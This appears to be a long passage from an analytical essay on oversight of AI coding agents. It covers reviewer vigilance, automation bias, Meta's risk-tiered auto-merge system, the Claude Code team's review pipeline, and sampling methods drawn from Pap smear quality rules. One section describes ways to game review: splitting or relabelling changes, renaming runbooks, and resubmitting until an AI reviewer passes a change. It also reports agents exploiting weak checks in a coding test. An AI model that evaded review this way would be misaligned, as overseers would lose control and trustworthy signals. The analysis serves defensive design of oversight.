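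Few remedies have worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including filming people as they searched, delaying their answers and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Planted targets were more successful. The researchers asked 102 students to find a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays, then added 50 displays with known answers and gave the students feedback on them. The students found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms.

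Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to the scans of travellers' bags. A company could do the same by occasionally showing developers a fake dangerous prompt. In a later experiment, though, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Practice with fake deletions might therefore do little to help a developer notice a command that leaks a password.

### Long sessions and reliable machines

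Attention also declines with time. Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching for brief signals detect fewer of them the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this result through 75 years of research. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within half an hour of monotonous work.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate does not show whether people have become worse at telling signals from noise or have started to demand more evidence before responding. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that demanding more evidence accounts for much of the decline. The cause matters to a manager because a break may help a tired reviewer but will not change anyone's expectation that the next prompt is safe. Anthropic's trial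 cannot separate the two explanations, because testers who had worked longer had also seen more harmless prompts.

People also rely on machines that are usually right. Researchers call this automation bias, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* gives the standard division into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where the person follows wrong advice.

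*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct suggestions were enough to build this trust, and expertise only partly protected against it. The system was simulated, so the results measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and cannot be applied directly to hospitals.

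Explanations from an AI do not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions are hard to give up because they save time and are usually right.

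### What reviewers catch in agents' code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to Anthropic's trial that deals with finished code. In the experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six small Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automated checks did not catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they left in place (79%), they rated their confidence at least four out of five when they handed in the code.

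Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Making the repair may account for part of the difference. Still, 5.8 minutes is close to the six minutes per change that the overloaded team of five reviewers had left. Success rose with Python skill, from 16.7% among beginners to 57.1% among advanced programmers, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

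Participants were more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a single success is enough to make people relax. The success rate also rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work, though practice may explain some of that improvement.

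Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label made them look at complex code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault in real projects that tests seldom reveal. Agents often write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. If the logic is wrong, a developer may later fix one copy and miss the other. Huang and colleagues represented each function's meaning as a list of numbers, then scored each pull request by the closest match between a new function and an existing one. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for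 people.

Huang and colleagues also ran reviewers' comments through software that classifies emotion. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* goes further, saying that reviewers "actually feel better about approving it."

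That claim goes further than the paper's evidence. The paper measured the tone of comments, not approvals or missed faults, and reviewers may see no point in getting angry at a bot. The duplication scores also come from a single project, crewAI. Agents' pull requests in that project were much less likely to be approved than human ones, whatever the tone of the comments. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), people or accounts other than the pull request's author approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests (11%) and 205 of 284 human ones (72%).

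The pattern held across the five projects in that comparison, where 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged. Once approved, both kinds were merged about 95% of the time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers clearly do not approve everything that agents submit, but neither a high rejection rate nor a high approval rate shows whether they catch the dangerous changes.

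Public records often don't show whether a person looked at a proposal at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub. Of the rest, 58.8% had only AI reviews, which leaves about 16% of the total with a recorded human review. Someone may have read the others without leaving a comment.

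The gap in review rates between agents' and people's pull requests disappears in projects that received both, where Duma and colleagues found that people reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Some of what counts as human review is therefore a person telling an AI tool to respond to an agent's work.

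Even a recorded approval may not show what the reviewer thought. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology start-up who found that a test in an agent's pull request failed in three of five runs, although the automated checks had passed. The problem was fixed before the merge. The same engineer also approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that a misleading figure was corrected. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead developer's account merged both changes without the correction.

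## Which changes can be merged without a person reading them?

A team that cannot read every change carefully can choose to merge some unread. Under risk-tiered review, the amount of human review depends on a change's estimated risk, so a spelling correction might need no human approval, while a change to the payment system might need approval from two people. If 60 of the 100 daily changes in the earlier example merge unread, the five reviewers can again spend the full 15 minutes on each of the other 40. They will probably need longer, because the easy changes no longer reach them.

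*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) recommends matching review to risk. A high-risk change might need security checks, independent tests, approval from whoever is responsible for that code and a trial release to a few users. A documentation change needs far less. But the risk is estimated before anyone has read the change, so a dangerous change wrongly rated as low-risk goes straight into the shared code.

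### How Meta's system picks changes

Adams and colleagues describe RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), Meta's system for merging changes without a person reading them, as a funnel with several stages. A change that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change. If a fixed script makes the same edit everywhere, such as replacing an outdated function, engineers approve the script once and RADAR accepts its changes without an AI review of each one. A language model's changes vary from file to file, so RADAR checks each one separately.

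Many of those changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for maintenance work such as deleting unused code. RACER follows runbooks, prepared prompts for one type of task each, and it merged about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. A runbook's changes can be merged unread only if, over the past 60 days, it caused no production incidents (faults that disrupt a live service) and people reverted and rejected few of its changes. It must also have merged enough changes for that record to be reliable. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if engineers have had to undo one's changes. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test," so that agents don't alter the testing system without a person reading the change.

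Under RADAR, people still review all changes that need additional reviews, as well as all changes to open-source code and to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.

RADAR then consults the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta first used the score to decide which changes could merge during code freezes, when most changes have to wait. RADAR ranks changes by their scores and admits only the safest part of the ranking. How large that part is depends on the source:

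| Who or what wrote the change | Risk score needed by default | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | None | Engineers have approved the script |
| RACER, trusted runbook | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap, AI review |
| RACER, other runbook | Safest 20% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap, AI review |
| Person | Safest 5% | Eligible author, no blocked files, AI review |

An AI reviewer then reads the change itself. It counts formatting, comments, added tests, added logging and the removal of unused code as signs of safety. Signs of risk include bugs, security holes and large structural changes. It approves a change only if every part falls into a safe category, nothing looks risky, and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Automated tests and other fixed checks must also pass.

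An approved change from an automated source waits a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during the delay. This resembles Apache's lazy consensus, in which silence counts as agreement. The delay protects the code only if somebody looks at the waiting changes, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often anyone has objected.

Meta also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on its safety record. The cap limits the damage a runbook can do before someone notices a problem.

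Changes written by people must meet a much stricter risk threshold than changes from a trusted runbook. This is probably because a runbook repeats one narrow task, so its past changes are a better guide to its next one. A human author must have a suitable job or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a group that takes turns responding when its service fails. A change that passes can merge immediately and be reviewed by a person afterwards. If it also meets a stricter set of criteria, it needs no human review.

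Each part of the company can adjust these settings. One part loosened the risk score requirement for automated changes so much that it relies almost entirely on the AI reviewer.

### What happened to the changes RADAR reviewed

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%). On its busiest day, it reviewed about 25,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted one third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

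Both rates use all the changes RADAR reviewed as the denominator, including about 200,000 that it did not merge. Some of those went to a human reviewer, and some may never have merged and so could not have caused an incident. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, the rates for those changes would be 1.6 times as high. These upper limits are just over half the revert rate for other changes and about one thirty-first of the incident rate.

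According to a footnote, experts examined every incident by hand. The wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. That is plausible, given how much reviewers miss, though the experts already knew what had gone wrong when they made this judgment.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%." This can't be right, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 77%, or 3.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70%. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time a change spends waiting for and undergoing review.

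### How much of the safety comes from selection

RADAR's changes might cause few incidents because its checks catch the dangerous ones, or because it takes only changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. We can estimate the second effect from an example Adams and colleagues give, in which the risk score flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful. The score flags 10,000 changes, and 60 of them are harmful, which is 6 per 1,000. The other 90,000 contain 40 harmful changes, or 0.44 per 1,000. The unflagged group therefore has about one thirteenth of the flagged group's rate of harm before anyone, human or machine, has reviewed a single change. In general, if a score flags a share *f* of changes and catches a share *c* of the harmful ones, the unflagged group's rate of harm relative to the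 flagged group's is

((1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*)) ÷ (*c*/*f*).

RADAR is pickier than this example, since it admits at most the safest half of changes from most sources. Meta has not published the score's accuracy at those thresholds, but a standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless changes form two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful ones centred higher. If the gap between the curves is wide enough to match Meta's example, the results are as follows:

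| Changes admitted | Share of all harmful changes among them | Rate of harm compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 50% | 6.2% | 1/15 |
| Safest 25% | 1.4% | 1/24 |
| Safest 20% | 0.9% | 1/28 |
| Safest 5% | 0.07% | 1/71 |

Meta's figure of one fiftieth lies inside this range. RADAR also selects changes by excluding financial code and favouring simple edits, such as deleting unused code, and sources with clean records. Selection alone could therefore explain the low incident rate. The true curves may have other shapes, so this does not prove that the AI reviewer is useless. Adams and colleagues say that the changes RADAR reviews are "qualitatively different" from those that people usually review.

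A manager deciding whether people should read these changes may not care why their incident rate is low. Meta does not publish the incident rate for other changes, but suppose it is one per 1,000. At one fiftieth of that rate, the 331,720 merged changes would cause about seven incidents. Reading each change for 15 minutes would take about 83,000 hours in total, so even reviewers who never missed anything would spend about 12,500 hours per incident prevented, compared with 250 hours if they read the other changes. This is the best argument for risk tiers, and it holds even if selection fully explains the low rate. But it covers only harm that is recorded as an incident, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may fix some faults without recording one.

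The cause of the low rate matters more when a company uses that rate as evidence that automated review can replace people, or as a reason to admit riskier changes. Adams and colleagues did not assign changes to RADAR at random, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

A randomised trial could measure how much harm human review prevents. Meta would take changes that have passed every stage of RADAR, merge a random half unread and send the other half to a human reviewer first. Both groups would have passed the same checks, so any difference in later harm would come from the human review. A third group could skip the AI review but pass every other stage, to measure what the AI review adds. It would be safest to limit that group to changes that are easy to undo.

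Incidents in this group are so rare, at one per 50,000 changes, that Meta would need roughly 2.3 million changes in each of the first two groups to have a good chance of detecting that human review halves the rate. People would have to read one of those groups in full, which is the work RADAR is supposed to save. Meta could shorten the trial by counting reverts, which are more common, or the faults that reviewers find before the merge.

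A company could also compare changes on either side of the risk threshold. If the threshold is the 50th percentile, changes at the 49th and 51st are about equally risky, but only the first can merge unread. If changes just below the threshold cause more trouble than those just above it, human review is probably preventing some harm. This method needs no random assignment, but it applies only to changes near the threshold. The ones just above it are also the changes that could next merge unread if the company raised the threshold.

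### How the Claude Code team does it

The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code uses risk tiers. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). In the team's view, whether a person read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team wants most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them.

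If the online shop's discount fix went through this process, Claude would first run the tests, build the program and check it for common mistakes. Then, still before the pull request existed, a second agent that hadn't seen the first one's work on the task would read the diff.

Automated checks test the change on several operating systems. A group of agents searches for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each suspected bug is real, and only the confirmed bugs appear on the pull request. A separate AI review looks for security problems. The change cannot merge while a finding from either review is open.

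A classifier then decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve the change. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's comparison of this process with a home-made one, lists the files for billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The discount fix affects what customers pay, so under a similar rule a person would have to approve it, and might ask which time zone the code uses.

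After approval, a merge queue runs the checks again with the change added to the latest version of the code. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. The new feature then goes first to Anthropic's own employees, behind a flag that lets the team turn it off without a new release, and gradually to customers. If something breaks, the team can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

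The classifier bases its decision on the change alone, whereas RADAR also uses the record of whoever or whatever wrote it. In the commentary *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, claudenews (2026) objects that the author's history and knowledge of the code usually matter, and that a small change can affect an unreliable old part of the program. Using the record also has a drawback, because a bad change can be merged on the basis of its author's good record.

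The Claude Code team reduced human review gradually, over more than six months. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explains that people reviewed every change at first. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch every problem in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. By July, Claude alone reviewed many changes to the outer parts of the product, but a named person still had to approve changes to the most critical parts, such as the instructions that Claude Code gives its model.

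Wu says that the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues" in those files. That can only cover known issues, found by human review or through later failures. The figure would still be 100% if people and the AI reviewer had both missed a fault that hadn't yet caused trouble. It is most convincing for files where faults are noticed quickly, such as the layout of a screen that Anthropic's employees look at every day.

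The team also tests the AI reviewer on past failures. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set, and according to paddo, any new version of the reviewer must score higher on that set. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating mistakes, but the set contains only failures that someone noticed.

### What the fall in reverts means

From June to September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts matters too, because users are affected by how many failures occur, even if a smaller share of changes fail. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number of reverts may have risen or fallen.

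The risk tiers are only one possible reason for the decline. Wu told Willison in July that the new model Fable was a "step change improvement," so the agents may have been writing better code. The mix of changes may also have shifted towards small, safe ones. And some failures never appear as reverts, because engineers can turn off a faulty feature with its flag or repair it with another change. The figures are evidence against the fear that moving most of the reading to machines would soon cause a wave of visible failures. But without a comparison group, they don't show how many failures the same team would have had with more human review.

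The process has also had failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight, and that an AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team says it still lacks one control.

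### Harm spread over many small changes

Both systems decide about one change at a time, but changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose an agent at the online shop adds customers' email addresses to the order record so that staff can find orders faster. A month later, another agent logs the whole order record whenever a discount code fails. A third agent then sends the logs to an outside company that analyses errors. That company now receives customers' email addresses without the customers' consent.

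The second change adds logging, which Meta's AI reviewer counts as a sign of safety. The third might get a closer look, but email addresses don't appear in its diff. A person who read all three changes might notice the problem, but nobody has that chance if they all merge unread. The volunteers who judged agents' requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did much better when the interface showed the combined effect of several steps. A company could do something similar by having a person review a month's combined changes to one part of the system, especially a part that handles personal data or money.

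Small changes can also add up when they repeat the same mistake. A runbook with a faulty prompt may make the same error in every file it touches, and at the highest cap it could merge 2,000 such changes in a day. Each change may be scored as safe because it is small.

A clean 60-day record gives less protection against this than it seems to. Suppose a runbook merges 10 changes a day and one in 1,000 of them causes an incident. Over 60 days it merges 600 changes, and its chance of a clean record is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. If Meta then raised the cap to 2,000 a day, the runbook would cause two incidents a day on average. Raising the cap in steps would reveal the problem before the cap got that high, and with less damage. At 100 changes a day, for example, the runbook would cause an incident about every ten days.

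The record also becomes less informative once a runbook is exempt from review, because a low rejection rate means little when people aren't reading the changes. And when a company replaces the model behind an agent, the old record describes the previous model's work. To address this, the Claude Code team runs its full set of tests on a new model before adopting it.

### Why the threshold tends to rise

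Growing volume pushes companies to leave more changes unread. If reviewers can read *C* changes a day and agents submit *N*, the share that has to merge unread is at least 1 − *C*/*N*, unless the queue grows or people read faster. This calculation doesn't account for how many of the changes are safe. For a team that can read 40 changes a day, the minimum unread share is 60% at 100 changes a day, 80% at 200 and 90% at 400. If a company's reviewers could just keep up before its volume grew twelvefold, about 92% of changes would have to merge unread.

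Meta raised its threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% during the study. Adams and colleagues write that the wider threshold did not make the system less safe, but their revert and incident rates cover the whole rollout and do not compare the periods before and after. The newly admitted changes could be considerably riskier than the earlier ones without much effect on the overall rate. In the bell-curve model, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% doubles the number of admitted changes but multiplies the number of harmful ones among them by 4.6. The admitted harmful changes would still be only about 6% of all harmful changes, so the decision may well have been right, but the published rates can't show whether it was.

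A threshold can also loosen without anyone changing it. RADAR's thresholds are percentiles, so if Meta updates the ranking as new changes arrive, the same share of changes will always qualify, even if agents take on more dangerous work and every change becomes twice as likely to cause an incident. A fixed limit on the estimated probability of harm would avoid this problem, but it would require accurate estimates.

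Within a year, Anthropic went from leaving the approval of code changes to people to testing agents that can approve them. In March, it announced an AI reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* and said, "It won't approve PRs — that's still a human call." On 24 November, it announced Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix them and, in a test version, approve them. Each team decides what may merge through its rules for protected branches and an optional policy file (Anthropic, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026). Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the company warned the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues."

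Models improved a great deal between March and November, so a higher threshold may be justified, but the way companies choose it is risky. Wang writes that the Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that does not raise reverts or incidents. A team with that aim keeps reducing review until reverts or incidents rise, and when the counts are small, a rise takes a long time to detect. If a team normally has two incidents a month and the true rate doubles to four, there is still about a 24% chance that the next month will bring two or fewer. By the time the increase is obvious, the team may have loosened its rules again.

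Reviewers also become less familiar with code they no longer read, which makes it harder to return to human review later. Adams and colleagues looked at how review spreads knowledge through Meta and concluded that the trade-off is favourable for now, because RADAR takes unusual changes. They add that this may no longer hold as RADAR takes more of them.

Some companies protect the rules themselves. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a process in which low-risk changes need one approval, which can come from an AI reviewer, while high-risk changes need approval from a person other than the author. Changes to the script that sorts them count as high-risk, so an agent cannot reclassify the payment system as low-risk without a person's approval. The team also labels every change that only an AI reviewer approved and reviews its decisions each week. Similarly, Claude Ship's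 command for submitting a developer's pending work will not commit changes to files that set rules for Claude or for the automated checks, so the developer has to commit those by hand. These measures stop agents from loosening the rules on their own, but people can still loosen them through a series of small changes that each seem reasonable.

### Authors who learn what counts as low risk

A risk score is based on past changes, and most of the people who wrote them had no reason to make them look safe. Once a low score gets a change merged sooner, authors have a reason to seek one. They can split a large change into pieces that each look minor, describe a change in behaviour as a tidy-up, or put new logic in a file that the rules don't cover. A team at Meta could get around the ban on runbooks with "test" in their names by choosing another name.

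Much of this splitting would be innocent, because small changes are easier to understand and reviewers have asked for them for decades. The engineers He and colleagues studied did not split their work into smaller pieces. But their company asked only for more merges, whereas risk tiers reward changes for looking simple.

Agents may learn to pass checks faster than people do, because a company can adjust their instructions or training until more of their changes pass. If engineers keep the prompts that get the most changes merged unread, they select for anything that gets past the checks, including both safer changes and better-disguised risks. Agents have already exploited weak checks elsewhere. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a test with long programming tasks, where researchers observed this in 13.8% of attempts.

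A harmful change is more likely to get past an AI reviewer if an agent can keep revising and resubmitting it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. RADAR partly prevents this by excluding a person's change from consideration after someone has rejected it. The Claude Code team's limit of three rounds also restricts retries, although the team introduced it to stop endless reviews.

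Hiding the criteria would make them harder to exploit, but honest authors would have trouble understanding why their changes were waiting. Meta could also look for authors whose changes often score just below the threshold, or who submit several related changes within a few hours. Neither pattern proves that anyone is avoiding review, so a person would have to read some of the changes to find out. Choosing changes at random would also include authors who avoid review without leaving a pattern.

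## Can reading a random sample replace reading everything?

Sampling means reading a randomly chosen share of changes instead of all of them. Suppose a company merges 30,000 changes a day, close to Anthropic's September peak, and people read 300 of them for 15 minutes each. That takes 75 hours a day, or 38 people reading for two hours each, while reading every change would take 3,750 people. But the other 29,700 changes enter the shared code unread, so the sample's value depends on how much people can learn from it about the rest.

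### What 300 changes can reveal

Let *p* be the share of changes that are bad and *n* the number that people read. A randomly chosen change is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are fine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one bad change is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose people read a random 300 of the 30,000 changes that agents propose each day. If 1% of changes are bad, the sample contains at least one bad change on about 95% of days, because the chance that all 300 are fine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one of the day's 30,000 changes is harmful, the chance that someone reads it is 300 in 30,000, or 1%.

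| Bad changes among the day's 30,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling works best against repeated mistakes. If a faulty prompt puts the same error into 2,000 changes, a 1% sample will include about 20 of them, and engineers can then search for the others. Sampling is nearly useless against harm spread over several changes, such as the three that together leaked email addresses from the online shop. The chance that a 1% sample includes all three is one in a million.

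Bad changes can remain even when a random sample contains none. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p*, the share of changes that are bad, at the largest value that would still produce a clean sample of *n* changes at least 5% of the time. That value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives roughly −*np* = −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean readings, up to about 1% of changes could still be bad, which is 300 a day. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 clean readings in a row. That would take 100 days, and the company may have replaced the model behind its agents by then.

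The limit depends on how many changes people read and very little on the total number. A company that grows from 2,500 changes a day to 30,000 can keep measuring its error rate with 300 readings. The number of bad changes still grows with volume, though, and at an error rate of 1% it rises from 25 a day to 300. Small teams benefit less from sampling, because a team with 100 changes a day that reads 10 of them at random needs 30 working days to collect 300 readings.

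All these figures depend on reviewers recognising every bad change they read. In the experiment with silent defects in agents' code, people resolved only 39% of the defects. If reviewers of the sample did no better, they would detect a problem affecting 1% of changes on 69% of days instead of 95%, and there could still be about 770 bad changes a day even if they reported no faults in 300 readings. A company that samples has time to spend an hour on each sampled change and can assign its best reviewers, and it probably should do both.

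Sampling, then, can show a company how often its agents go wrong, but it cannot be relied on to stop a rare disaster.

### Checking a risk score or an AI reviewer

Sampling is most useful for changes that a risk score or an AI reviewer has already passed. Without sampling, people see only the changes that the system sends to them, and any bad changes it passed stay hidden until something breaks.

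Medical laboratories in the United States check their Pap smear results by re-reading a sample of them. In a Pap smear, a laboratory worker searches a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or its precursors. Press reports about careless laboratories in the 1980s helped bring about a 1988 law and national rules. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a qualified person to re-read at least 10% of the cases that these workers judged negative. The laboratory must choose the cases at random, include patients at higher risk, and finish re-reading before it reports the results.

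*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains why laboratories must choose the slides they re-read at random. Checking one worker's slides, or one group of patients, is a good way to find problems, but only random re-reading shows what share of abnormal slides the whole laboratory misses. In the guide's example, workers find 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and a re-reading of the other 980 finds five more. The laboratory therefore missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, or 20%. The guide treats a miss rate above 20% as a possible sign of a problem and gives about 5% as the lowest rate achievable when people read slides by hand.

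The same calculation works for an AI reviewer. Suppose it stops 600 bad changes in a day and passes 29,400 changes, and people find 3 bad ones in a random 300 of those it passed. Each change they read represents 98 that the AI reviewer passed, so it missed about 294 bad changes and its miss rate is 294/(600 + 294), or 33%. Because the sample contained only three bad changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 59%. If the daily results stayed the same for ten days, the range would narrow to between 25% and 41%.

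This calculation leaves out faults that both readers overlook. If the AI reviewer and the people checking it each caught 39% of faults independently, the measured miss rate would be 38%, while the true rate would be 61%. The CDC guide tells laboratories to re-read slides with ordinary care so that the result reflects routine work, but a software company that wants to know how many faults got through needs its second readers to be much more careful than the first.

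The US rules also limit how fast people read. Under the regulation in the eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours or take less than eight hours to examine that many, which leaves about five minutes for each. Supervisors set a lower limit for anyone whose results call for it and reassess it at least every six months. Under the regulation, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target." Draft standards from New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) would allow only 80 gynecologic slides. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that US regulators set higher limits for computer-assisted reading, allowing 200 slides a day with the first device, approved in 2003, and 170 with another maker's device five years later.

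A cap on changes per reviewer would stop a software team from clearing its queue by quietly reading faster. Changes over the cap would have to wait or be merged unread, and a manager could count them.

The Pap smear rules are a weaker precedent for reading only a sample, because somebody has already examined every slide once and the 10% get a second reading. They support having people re-read a share of what an AI reviewer passes, but not leaving 99% of changes without any review. Patients also come back for more tests, which give the laboratory another chance to catch a lesion it missed. According to the CDC guide, a laboratory that misses a quarter of abnormal slides would miss the same patient's lesion three years in a row only 1.6% of the time, if the errors were independent. A harmful change may get only one review before it does damage. Abnormal cells also look much the same from one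 year to the next, whereas a new model may make mistakes that its reviewers have never seen.

Wales chose instead to give every negative or inadequate slide a quick second look. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the country's cervical screening programme, experts recommended this 60-second check because it prevented as many missed cases as re-reading 10% of the slides at normal speed. A 10% sample can catch at most a tenth of the missed cases, so a quick look at every slide only needs to catch a tenth of them to do as well.

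Spending one minute on each of the 30,000 code changes takes 500 hours. In that time, people could instead read a random sample of 2,000 changes, or 6.7%, for 15 minutes each. Even if these careful readers caught every fault in their sample, the quick look would stop more harm if it caught over 6.7% of all bad changes. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands while clicking through prompts, so skimming might beat sampling at stopping obvious dangers. Skimming would do little against faults that a reader can see only by understanding the code, and it would not give the company a trustworthy error rate.

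### Reading more of the risky changes

Most of the changes reviewers read in a simple random sample were never likely to cause trouble. In stratified sampling, reviewers group the changes by risk and draw a separate random sample from each group, so they can read a larger share of the risky ones.

Suppose 3,000 of the day's changes are high-risk and 5% of them are bad, while 27,000 are low-risk and 0.1% are bad, for a total of 177 bad changes. If reviewers read a simple random sample of 300, they will see about 30 high-risk changes and find about two bad changes overall. If they randomly sample 200 high-risk changes and 100 low-risk ones, they will find about ten. To estimate the total, they multiply the share of bad changes in each sample by the size of its group and add the results. Applying the share of bad changes among all 300 to the whole day's changes would greatly overestimate the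 total, because high-risk changes are overrepresented in the sample.

The best split depends on the company's goal. To find as many bad changes as possible, reviewers should read 300 changes from the high-risk group and none from the low-risk group. To estimate the total number of bad changes as precisely as possible, they should divide the 300 readings in proportion to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the size of a group and *p* is the share of its changes that are bad. That gives 130 readings to the high-risk group and 170 to the low-risk group, and cuts the typical error in the estimated total from about 133 changes to about 87. The company has to guess each *p* before it starts, but it can correct the split as results come in.

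Laboratories have tested the idea on Pap smears. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a laboratory that received slides from 11 clinics and other sources. Its staff re-read every negative slide from sources where more than 20% of diagnoses were positive, and 5% of the negatives from the rest. They found a false negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% when they re-read a random 10%. The figure was higher because staff were looking where mistakes were most likely, so it does not mean that the laboratory was less accurate than it had thought.

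A company that reads only high-risk changes will never learn that its risk score is wrong about the others. If it reads 100 low-risk changes and finds no problems, then by the rule of three up to 3% of the low-risk group could still be bad, or 810 changes a day, far more than the high-risk group contains. This is a good reason to keep a fair number of readings for low-risk changes, especially if they merge without any other human review.

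Changes can also be grouped by source. If one runbook produces 300 changes a day and a tenth of them are bad, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the company's overall error rate. A simple random sample of 300 from all the company's changes has about a one in four chance of including any of that runbook's bad changes. Reading 30 of the runbook's changes would almost certainly reveal the problem.

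Reviewers can also use past failures to decide where to look. The eCFR requires a laboratory that finds a high-grade lesion to review the patient's negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. After an incident, a software company could likewise review earlier changes made by the same agent or to the same part of the code.

### Planting known faults

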